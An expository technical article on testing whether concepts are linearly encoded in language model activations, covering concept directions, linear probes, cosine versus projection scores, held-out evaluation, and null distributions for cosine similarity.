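# Testing whether concepts are linearly encoded in language model activations using cosine similarity

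## What it means for a concept to be linearly encoded

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. In doing so it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which interpretability researchers study to find out what information they carry. One widespread idea is that a concept, such as politeness or the French language, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To test this, researchers commonly measure the cosine similarity between a candidate direction and many activations, then look at how the values are distributed. They usually take two separate peaks as a sign that the model encodes the concept along that direction, and one broad hump as a sign that it does not, or does so only by degrees. Neither interpretation is safe without a clear definition of "the model encodes the concept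 linearly", a phrase researchers have used to mean several different things.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, or layers. Inside each block, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step works on each token separately. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) explains that each block outputs one vector per token. This vector is called the hidden state, or activation. It typically has several thousand entries, and models range from 30 or fewer blocks to 80 or more. For example, a hypothetical model of ordinary size, with 32 blocks and 4,096 entries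 per vector, produces 500 × 32 = 16,000 hidden states for a 500-token conversation, or about 65.5 million numbers.

Attention lets a token's hidden state depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole text, so researchers often use it to represent the text.

A block adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. In the notation of *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026),

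$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_0$ is the token embedding. The hidden state after layer $\ell$ is therefore the embedding plus everything that the blocks up to $\ell$ have added. This running sum is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. In their account each layer "reads" the stream through a linear projection and "writes" by adding a vector back, and what one layer writes stays in place unless another layer cancels it. (They set aside layer normalization, a rescaling step, which complicates the algebra without changing the picture much.)

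This architecture is a reason to think in terms of directions. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so individual coordinates of a hidden state need not mean anything. Each layer also starts with a linear step, so later layers can read whatever lies along a direction without further processing. Neuroscientists similarly often call information explicit when one plausible stage of further processing can extract it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines think about representation, cautions that such a standard always depends on assumptions about what the reader of the information can do.

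### The hypothesis, strong and weak

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, informally state the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space. The usual example predates transformers and comes from 2013 word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one vector for gender separated both pairs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, with popularizing the phrase. By their count, it appeared in 2 new papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

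Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a concept to be linearly encoded. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the 2022 definition conflated two claims about features, the field's usual word for concepts or properties that a model represents. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features add and scale, meaning that the vectors of two features sum when both are present and a feature's vector grows with its intensity. Olah considers the second claim more fundamental because most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but very little could adapt to features that do not add. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) still finds no consensus on the right formulation.

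Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features correspond to directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because many examples of linear features provide little evidence about features nobody has found yet. He later wrote that he should have been more confident and said that the strong form was wrong.

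How easily evidence can refute the strong form depends on whether it covers all features or allows exceptions. Lee and colleagues phrase it as covering all features, so a single counterexample is enough to refute their version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provides one, models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. This counterexample does not refute the version in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which covers "all or the vast majority" of features. Refuting that version would take something like a full inventory of a model's features, which nobody has.

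### Why the weak form is hard to refute

The weak form of the hypothesis claims only that some concepts are linearly encoded, so even a convincing experiment showing that a model does not encode a particular concept linearly cannot refute it. A defender can reply that the hypothesis never covered that concept. Lee and colleagues make this complaint and conclude that the weak form, despite its name, is the harder one to handle.

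Read literally, the weak form is the claim that at least a few linear features exist, and existing examples already establish this. Researchers who invoke it usually want to assume more, namely that the concept they are studying is linear in the model they are studying. The weak form doesn't justify that assumption. Examples from other settings don't justify it either, because Lee and colleagues collect cases in which changing one detail of the set-up reversed the answer to whether a concept was linear.

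Whether a concept appears linearly encoded can depend on the dataset and on exactly how the feature is defined. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogy puzzles in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In 2023, researchers trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property from hidden states, on a small model of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like a non-linear encoding. But probes trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces reached 99% at the fourth layer, so the board was linearly readable in terms the researchers had not tried at first.

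The direction that encodes a concept can also change from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared directions across layers in models with 28 to 34 layers. The vector for a single property changed direction so much that averaging it over layers meant averaging nearly orthogonal vectors. Even the most stable direction in the comparison had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.5 with itself 14 to 16 layers away.

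Theory does not settle whether a concept is linearly encoded in a given model. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved in a simplified setting that next-token training and gradient descent together favour linear encodings. Lee and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind apply to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, a mismatch they list as an open problem. Each new model also has a new activation space, and results from earlier models are at best suggestive about it.

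### A definition that can fail

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to give up on features in general and make a claim about one. Fix a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it and a distribution $D$ of input texts. Then specify the feature $f$: a function $y_f$ that gives its correct value for every text $x$, a loss $\ell_f$ that puts a number on each error, and a tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$. Write $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ for the hidden state that the model produces for $x$ at that location. The model linearly represents the feature at $l$ over $D$ if and only if

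$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big]\le \varepsilon .$$

This means that there is a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that multiplying the hidden state by $W$ and adding $b$ gives an answer whose average loss over the texts in $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For a yes-or-no concept, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is one minus the accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires a linear rule that is right at least 95% of the time.

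Hazenoot and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a sentence from company reports or the news concerns environmental, social or governance matters, three categories investors use to assess firms. With the blanks filled in for their best environmental result, the definition reads as follows.

| Symbol | What it fixes | Environmental case |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | the model | Qwen-3-8B |
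| $l$ | the source of the hidden states | last token, 35 layers jointly |
| $D$ | the texts to average over | sentences from reports and news, some of them selected by keyword |
| $y_f$ | the correct answer | experts' yes-or-no labels |
| $\ell_f$ | the cost of an error | 1 if wrong, 0 if right |
| $\varepsilon$ | the tolerated average cost | the researcher's choice |

The probe's accuracy was 0.951 ± 0.010, an average loss of about 0.049. This is well within a tolerance of 0.10, but too close to 0.05 to tell whether the claim holds at that tolerance. Because the probe used 35 layers at once, we can't use this result to identify any particular layer that carries the concept.

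On governance, accuracy with the same model was 0.859, so the claim fails at 0.10 for this probe. This failure is not conclusive, because the definition requires only that some suitable $W$ and $b$ exist, and a better-trained probe might find them. No method in the comparison met the 0.10 tolerance on these labels, and even the best classifier trained specifically for governance sentences reached only 0.897. However, a classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs scored 0.856, so much of the information the probe used from the hidden states may have been vocabulary.

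The tolerance $\varepsilon$ must be small enough to exclude trivial rules. The definition allows $W = 0$, which gives a rule that ignores the hidden state. If only 2% of the texts contain the concept, a rule that always answers "no" has an average loss of 0.02, so $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than 0.02 to exclude it. The loss must also be averaged over the distribution, not just the sample. With 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 training examples, some linear rule will almost always reproduce any labelling of those examples, even a random one, which is why probing studies score their probes on held-out texts.

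The definition covers reading a concept out but not how the model stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the first linear accessibility and the second linear representation. To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose a model stores "cat" as the vector (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), and adds the two when both apply. A happy text with no cat has the hidden state (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with the cat vector is 0.6, a high value for an absent concept. The dot product of the hidden state with the probe vector (1, −0.75), however, is 1 when the text contains a cat and 0 when it doesn't, whether or not the text is happy. The probe therefore reads the concept perfectly, but this best direction for reading it (cosine 0.8 with the cat vector) differs from the direction in which the model stores it. Anyone who proposes a concept direction should say which of the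 two they mean.

### Formation and use

Everything so far concerns what Lee and colleagues call representation formation, which is whether the model turns text into a hidden state from which the concept can be read linearly. The other half of their definition concerns representation use, which is how the hidden state affects the output. Testing use requires a feature that passes the formation test and an intervention $\mathcal{I}_f$ that alters the hidden state, for instance by adding a vector to it. The model then runs on texts from $D$ with $\mathcal{I}_f(\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x))$ in place of the original hidden state. If the output shifts as it should for a real change in the feature, the model causally uses the representation. For example, if the feature is politeness, pushing the hidden state towards "polite" should make the reply more polite.

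A model may encode a concept without using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that networks encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. It also cites a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to the size of that effect. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that reads the height of a red mug from the hidden states of a robot-control model. The reading may be accurate, but the robot may still reach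 for the same spot after someone edits the encoded height.

The cosine test starts from a fixed vector that someone has proposed as the direction of a concept at one layer of one model, whereas a probe learns its direction from labelled examples. Researchers compute the cosine between this vector and the hidden states of many tokens, taken from texts with and without the concept. They treat the shape of the resulting distribution as evidence about whether the model encodes the concept along that vector.

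The test addresses only a narrow version of formation. If the cosines separate texts with the concept cleanly from texts without it, then a $W$ and a $b$ that satisfy the definition very likely exist. This is not quite certain, because the cosine divides by the length of the hidden state and so is not a linear function of it. If the cosines do not separate the texts, the result counts against the proposed vector at that layer, but another vector may still work. The test provides no evidence about use, because it never changes a hidden state.

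## How the direction and the cosine score are computed

Before running the cosine test, a researcher has to choose the texts, the token, the layer, and a method for computing a concept direction from the hidden states. Because of these choices, two careful researchers studying the same concept in the same model can get very different directions.

### Texts, token and layer

The two sets of texts should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. If the polite texts are longer than the rude ones, a direction built from them will partly track length. Researchers therefore often write texts in pairs with the same topic and nearly the same wording. Subtracting one text's hidden state from the other's cancels whatever the pair shares (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). Anything that differs consistently within the pairs remains after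 the subtraction, so if every polite text contains "please", the direction may mostly track that word.

Most studies take the hidden state of the last token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared this with taking the maximum over all tokens, for two concepts (truthfulness and positive sentiment) in three models. The last token separated the classes better in every case. For each model and category, Hazenoot and colleagues tried the last token, the mean and the maximum, and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on validation sentences. They then compared methods on 500 separate test sentences.

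Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer in advance, a little under halfway up the model (layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example), and checked ten depths afterwards. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it (0.5 is guessing). Averaged over concepts, the AUC at their chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model, so the exact layer mattered little for whether some direction could separate the classes. The layer matters much more for which direction separates them, since the vector for one concept can change direction almost completely between distant layers. A vector should therefore be compared only with hidden states from the layer it came from.

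### Difference in means

The simplest direction is the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \mu_\pm = \frac{1}{n_\pm}\sum_{i \in \pm} h_i .$$

It requires no training and has no settings to adjust.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used this method to study why language models, like people, tend to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is true. They built 1,280 syllogisms from 64 logical forms and ten triples of terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions ("Some dogs are canines") and half had false ones ("Some dogs are cats"), with the same mix of valid and invalid forms in each half. The models judged whether each argument was valid. To get a validity vector, the researchers took the hidden states at the last token before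 the answer and subtracted the average for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They computed a plausibility vector in the same way from a second task, in which the model judged single statements true or false.

The cosines in this study compare two directions, not a hidden state with a direction. Bertolazzi and colleagues kept only the layers where adding or subtracting the vector flipped more than 75% of the model's answers. In those layers, the cosine between validity and plausibility was 0.48 to 0.64 in their two main models. As controls, they compared validity with harmlessness (0.10 to 0.13) and with a vector for whether one term is broader than another (−0.12 to −0.17). These results make it unlikely that any two yes-or-no tasks would produce similar vectors.

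The choice of labels is more debatable. The researchers sorted arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, because they wanted to know what the model itself treats as valid. But a model that confuses validity with plausibility will sort the arguments partly by plausibility. The accuracies reported for Qwen2.5-32B imply that, when it answered directly, roughly 70% of the arguments it called valid had true conclusions, compared with roughly 35% of those it called invalid. This imbalance would add some plausibility to the validity vector even if the model stored the two concepts at right angles. It probably doesn't fully explain the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors, though, because the imbalance shrank a great deal when the models reasoned step by step before answering, while the similarity did not change significantly.

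### Linear probes

The difference in means does not depend on how widely hidden states scatter around their class averages. Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates and that the class averages differ by 2 in each. Individual states scatter around their class average independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The mean difference weights both coordinates equally, so the noise in the first coordinate lowers its AUC to 0.61. A direction that gives almost no weight to the first coordinate has an AUC of 0.92. The cosine between these two directions is 0.71.

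When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best direction is the Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which gives less weight to noisy directions. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker used

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the difference in means, and a smaller one corrects more strongly for the scatter. In all six combinations of model and concept, separation was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per dimension. The AUC on new texts was then 0.96 to 0.98, whereas the plain difference in means reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

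At an AUC of 0.60, the difference-in-means scores of the two classes overlap so much that a histogram would normally show a single hump, even though a different direction at the same layer separates the same texts almost perfectly. Overlapping scores from a difference in means are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a linear encoding of the concept.

Most researchers who want a better-separating direction train a logistic regression. It estimates the probability that the concept is present as

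$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top \tilde h + b), \qquad \tilde h = (h - m) \oslash s,$$

where $m$ and $s$ hold the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training data, and $\oslash$ means division coordinate by coordinate. Training looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best predict the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Because the weights apply to rescaled coordinates, anyone who wants their cosine with ordinary hidden states must first divide each weight by its entry in $s$. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) includes this step. Omitting it gives the cosine between vectors in two different coordinate systems.

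Even after this correction, the weights usually point in a quite different direction from the mean difference. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had models solve reasoning problems step by step. They copied the resulting hidden states, one at a time, into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and labelled each state by whether the answer was then correct. They trained 150 probes to predict this label and computed each probe's activation pattern, $\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$, which describes how hidden states change as the probe's score changes. The pattern was almost identical to the difference in means (median cosine 0.99), but the median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

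A probe can put weight on a coordinate only to cancel noise, just as the best direction for reading "cat" in the previous section's example had to subtract the contribution of "happy". A difference in means is closer to the direction in which the model stores the concept, as long as nothing else in the texts varies with the concept.

Probe weights also depend more than differences in means on which texts are used for training. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The least similar pair among the five versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* used a harsher check that split the topics into halves and built a direction from each. For English text in one model, agreement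 between the halves was 0.858 for differences in means and 0.516 for probe weights. For Yoruba, the figures were 0.105 and −0.016, so the two halves gave nearly unrelated directions with either method.

Several different directions can separate the same classes well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, found three distinct directions using a difference in means, a covariance-adjusted difference in means and a logistic regression, and each separated the classes cleanly. A two-peaked distribution along one of these directions does not rule out similar peaks along the others.

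### One word against many others

Writing contrasting texts takes work, and for some concepts it is unclear what the opposite would be. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing a word with other words. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and recorded the hidden state at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. From this he subtracted the average hidden state at the same position over 100 baseline words:

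$$v_{\text{aquariums}} = h(\text{aquariums}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{u} h(u).$$

Lindsey made 50 such vectors for his main experiments. Each uses only one prompt for the word itself, although the subtracted term is an average. The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common but leaves anything specific to that word, possibly including its spelling or rarity. As evidence that the vectors represent the right concepts, Lindsey reports that adding them strongly enough to a model's hidden states made the word influence the model's replies.

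In one experiment, Lindsey told the model to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He computed the cosine between the "aquariums" vector and the hidden state at each token of the copied sentence, and did the same with vectors for unrelated control words. The cosines for "aquariums" were higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, and in both cases they were higher than those for the control words.

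Comparing the two instructions gives stronger evidence than comparing with the control words, because the sentence and the vector are the same under both instructions. The comparison with the control words is weaker evidence of "thinking" because the word "aquariums" appears in both prompts, and attention could carry it forward to the copied sentence. Lindsey also tested other prompts that mention the word in positive and negative phrases, and found that the gap in scores between them was much smaller or absent. The design is still limited because the vector comes from the token before a reply and the scores come from tokens within one, so a low cosine could mean that the model encodes the concept differently at those positions.

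### Cosine, projection and probe score

With a direction in hand, there are three common ways to score a hidden state $h$:

$$\cos(h,v) = \frac{h^\top v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \mathrm{proj}(h,v) = \frac{h^\top v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \mathrm{probe}(h) = w^\top h + b .$$

The projection is the length of the hidden state's component along the direction, and it equals the cosine multiplied by $\|h\|$, the length of the hidden state. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses the dot product without dividing by the direction's length, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) subtracts the training mean from $h$ before projecting. Neither change affects the ranking of hidden states by projection, but subtracting the mean before taking a cosine can change the ranking by cosine.

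If the probe's weights lie along $v$, the probe score and the projection also rank hidden states identically. The cosine may rank them differently because it divides each projection by the hidden state's norm. For example, a hidden state with projection 6 and norm 100 has a cosine of 0.06, while one with projection 4 and norm 50 has a higher cosine of 0.08. The cosine and the projection always have the same sign, so a cut-off at zero gives the same boundary for both. At any other cut-off, the boundary is a plane for the projection and a cone around $v$ for the cosine.

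The difference is most visible across layers, because the norm of the residual stream tends to grow as blocks add to it. Suppose the projection on a direction is 5 at both an early layer, where the norm is 50, and a later layer, where the norm is 200. The cosine falls from 0.10 to 0.025. The squared cosine, which is the share of the hidden state's squared norm that lies along the direction, falls from 1% to about 0.06%. Both fall because the blocks have added a lot in other directions, while the concept's component is unchanged.

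Projections are also hard to compare between models because hidden states differ in scale. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.1 in LLaMA and 63 to 84 in Gemma, so a projection of 5 would be huge in LLaMA and negligible in Gemma. Multiplying all hidden states by a constant changes projections but leaves cosines unchanged.

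Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalise this point by asking which changes of coordinates leave each quantity unchanged. Rotation preserves both cosines and lengths, uniform scaling preserves only cosines, and stretching some coordinates more than others preserves neither. For example, the hidden state (3, 4) and a mean difference of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6. Doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state turns them into (6, 4) and (2, 0), and the cosine becomes 0.83. A probe with weights (1, 0) still gives a score of 3 if its first weight is halved to compensate. Cosines on standardised hidden states are therefore different measurements from cosines on raw ones, and a study should state which it used.

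Stretching also matters in attention, where the model compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products. In ordinary dot-product attention, stretching all the queries and applying the opposite change to the keys changes the angles between the keys but doesn't alter what the model computes. Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine between keys is not a property of the model's computation. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so the objection doesn't apply to cosine tests there.

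### For and against dividing by length

The main argument for the cosine is that the next block does something very similar. Most current models apply a form of layer normalization called RMSNorm to the hidden state before a block reads it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\; h}{\|h\|},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $g$ is a list of learned multipliers and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. If all the multipliers are 1, the projection of the result on the concept direction is exactly $\sqrt{d}\cos(h,v)$. With 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 64. In the layer example above, the next block would receive a component of 6.4 at the early layer and 1.6 at the later one, even though the projection in the residual stream was 5 at both. On this view the fall in cosine is real, because the concept takes up less of what the next block reads.

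An experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas supports the idea that direction matters more than length. For each question, they built a vector mainly from the hidden states that had led to the right answer, and turned the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt towards it. Accuracy was 54% in LLaMA and 56% in Qwen when they turned it a quarter of the way, and 85% and 86% when they turned it all the way. They also replaced the hidden state with the vector at different lengths, and accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% from half to four times the normal length.

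At a quarter of the normal length, however, accuracy dropped to 70% in LLaMA and 60% in Qwen. A likely reason is that normalization applies only to the copy of the hidden state that a block reads. The residual stream itself keeps its length, and later blocks add their outputs to it, so the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Cosine similarity does not measure how easily later blocks could obscure the concept in this way.

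The learned multipliers are a further complication because they change the relative sizes of the coordinates before the block uses them. A later block may also have larger weights for a direction that has become a small part of the stream, in which case a cosine of 0.025 could be as usable as 0.10 was earlier. The cosine may also differ between two tokens because unrelated content increased the norm of one hidden state. Reporting the projection and the norm with the cosine takes no extra computation and makes this easy to spot. If the cosine differs but the projection does not, the difference came from the norm.

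### Testing the direction on new data

A direction tends to separate the texts it was built from better than any others, and with thousands of dimensions this illusion can be very large. Consider hidden states that are pure noise, with $d$ independent coordinates of variance $\sigma^2$, and give them random labels, with $n$ examples in each class. There is nothing to find. But the two class averages will differ slightly in every coordinate by chance, and the difference has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ per coordinate. Added up over all $d$ coordinates, the squared length of the mean difference is about $2d\sigma^2/n$. Individual hidden states scatter along this direction with a standard deviation of about $\sigma$, so the gap between the classes, in standard deviations, is

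$$\frac{\sqrt{2d\sigma^2/n}}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}} .$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the gap is about 9 standard deviations. A histogram of the cosines would show two peaks, near −0.07 and +0.07, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016. There would be nothing between the peaks, so the result would look perfect. On fresh noise, the same direction would give one peak at zero.

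Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which makes the false gap smaller. An effective number of dimensions, the participation ratio, then replaces $d$ in the formula. It is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues (the variances along its main axes), divided by the sum of their squares. If this ratio is 100, the false gap with 100 examples per class is about 1.4 standard deviations. The histogram no longer splits in two, but the AUC on the training data is still 0.84, which could easily pass for that of a moderately successful direction. Shrinking the false gap to 0.2 standard deviations would take 5,000 examples per class.

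These figures are for a difference in means, which isn't optimized to separate the examples. A probe trained to separate them can fit even random labels perfectly, so both kinds of direction must be scored on texts not used to build them. Those texts must also be independent of the training texts, so Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all hidden states from one question on the same side of the split. Every other choice that affects the score must also be made without the test texts. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the strength of the probe's penalty using only training questions. Someone who tries 32 layers and reports the best test result has in effect trained on the test set.

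Testing a direction on new texts from the same source rules out chance patterns, but does not show that the direction works elsewhere. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each LLaMA probe to the other 24 reasoning tasks, the average AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.84 on new questions from the probe's own task. New texts also don't help if the two classes differ in some irrelevant way throughout the dataset. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the best probe reached 0.97, but a classifier that used only surface features of the prompts came within 17 points of it.

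## What a cosine value should be compared with

A cosine of 0.05 between a hidden state and a politeness direction might be unusually large, even though the maximum is 1, because most unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines closer to zero than that. To check, a researcher needs to compare it with the null distribution, which is the distribution of values the cosine would take if the direction had nothing to do with politeness. Researchers can define this distribution in several reasonable ways, and the same cosine can be unusual under one definition and ordinary under another.

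### Random directions

The simplest null distribution comes from directions chosen at random, with every direction equally likely. Take any hidden state and rotate the coordinates until the first axis points along it, which leaves all cosines unchanged. The cosine between the hidden state and a random unit vector $u$ is then just $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so $u_1^2$ is $1/d$ on average. Since $u_1$ is as likely to be negative as positive, its mean is zero. Therefore

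$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{SD}[\cos] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore 3.2 standard deviations above zero, and a random direction would give a cosine beyond ±0.05 about 0.14% of the time. An appendix to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the exact density of this cosine, $z$, in $d$ dimensions. It is proportional to $(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ and is almost a normal curve when $d$ is large.

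This result holds for every hidden state in every model, because only the direction is random. But researchers compute concept directions from hidden states rather than drawing them at random, so the directions tend to share whatever structure the hidden states have. A cosine far outside the random range shows that the direction isn't arbitrary, but a direction computed from meaningless labels might have given the same cosine.

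### Directions computed from hidden states

Hidden states typically vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, and they tend to share a large common component. Researchers call these tendencies anisotropy. To isolate the effect of the uneven variation, suppose we subtract the common component so that the hidden states average to zero.

Let $x$ and $y$ be two independent hidden states of this kind, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The squared dot product of $x$ and $y$ averages $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and the squared length of each averages $\sum_i \lambda_i$. If the lengths don't vary too much, then

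$$\mathrm{Var}[\cos(x,y)] \approx \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}},$$

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. If all the eigenvalues are equal, PR equals $d$ and the spread is the same as for random directions. If PR is 50, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and a cosine of 0.05 is only 0.35 standard deviations above zero. It doesn't take much to bring the participation ratio down this far. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a single direction that holds 14% of the variance is enough, even if the other directions share the rest equally.

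If the labels are random, the difference in means has the same spread across directions as the hidden states. With $n$ texts in each of the two groups, its covariance is $2\Sigma/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale, so this difference lines up with a new hidden state about as well as another hidden state would. With a participation ratio of 50, cosines of 0.1 or 0.2 would be routine.

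Older models show both parts of anisotropy clearly. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) computes the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in 13 models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT. The standard deviations of these cosines were 1.3 to 3.2 times $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation was 0.054, while $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.036. (Luisto calls $1/\sqrt{d}$ the expected cosine of two random vectors, but it is the standard deviation. The expected cosine is zero.) These figures can't be converted directly into participation ratios because Luisto did not subtract the common component.

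*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) examines the unembedding vectors of 17 newer models. A model multiplies these vectors with its final hidden state to score each possible next token. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix describing their distribution was between 2,600 and 284,000 times the smallest, but this compares only the two ends of the range. In Qwen 2.5, the top tenth of directions held 27% of the variance, so the participation ratio could still be high. A researcher who runs a cosine test has to compute the participation ratio for the hidden states at the layer being tested.

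The figure $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ is also typical only of directions drawn from the data. For a given unit direction $v$, the standard deviation of the cosines is roughly the square root of the share of variance along $v$. A direction with 2% of the variance gives 0.14, and one with 0.01% gives 0.01. Real concept directions may be closer to the second. Acharya and colleagues computed differences in means for 27 concepts from final-layer hidden states. These directions lay mostly where the variance was low, and in most models more so than random directions did. However, they measured variance on the unembedding vectors, and the hidden states might behave differently. If the same pattern holds for hidden states, a cosine of 0.05 with a real concept direction could be large for that direction but ordinary for directions drawn from the data.

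### The shared mean and centring

The average cosine between two token embeddings in Luisto's data was 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.53 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Most pairs of words have little to do with each other, so these values mainly reflect a component that nearly all the embeddings share. The same thing can happen between hidden states and a concept direction. Write each hidden state as $h = m + x$, where $m$ is the mean of all hidden states and $x$ is what is particular to this one. Then

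$$\cos(h,v) = \frac{m^\top v + x^\top v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The term $m^\top v$ is the same for every token. If the mean accounts for a share $s$ of the average squared length, the cosines centre on roughly $\sqrt{s}\,\cos(m,v)$. With a share of 80% and a cosine of 0.3 between the mean and the direction, this baseline is $0.89 \times 0.3 \approx 0.27$. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives a similar approximation for two random vectors with non-zero means, dividing the dot product of the means by the product of the average lengths.

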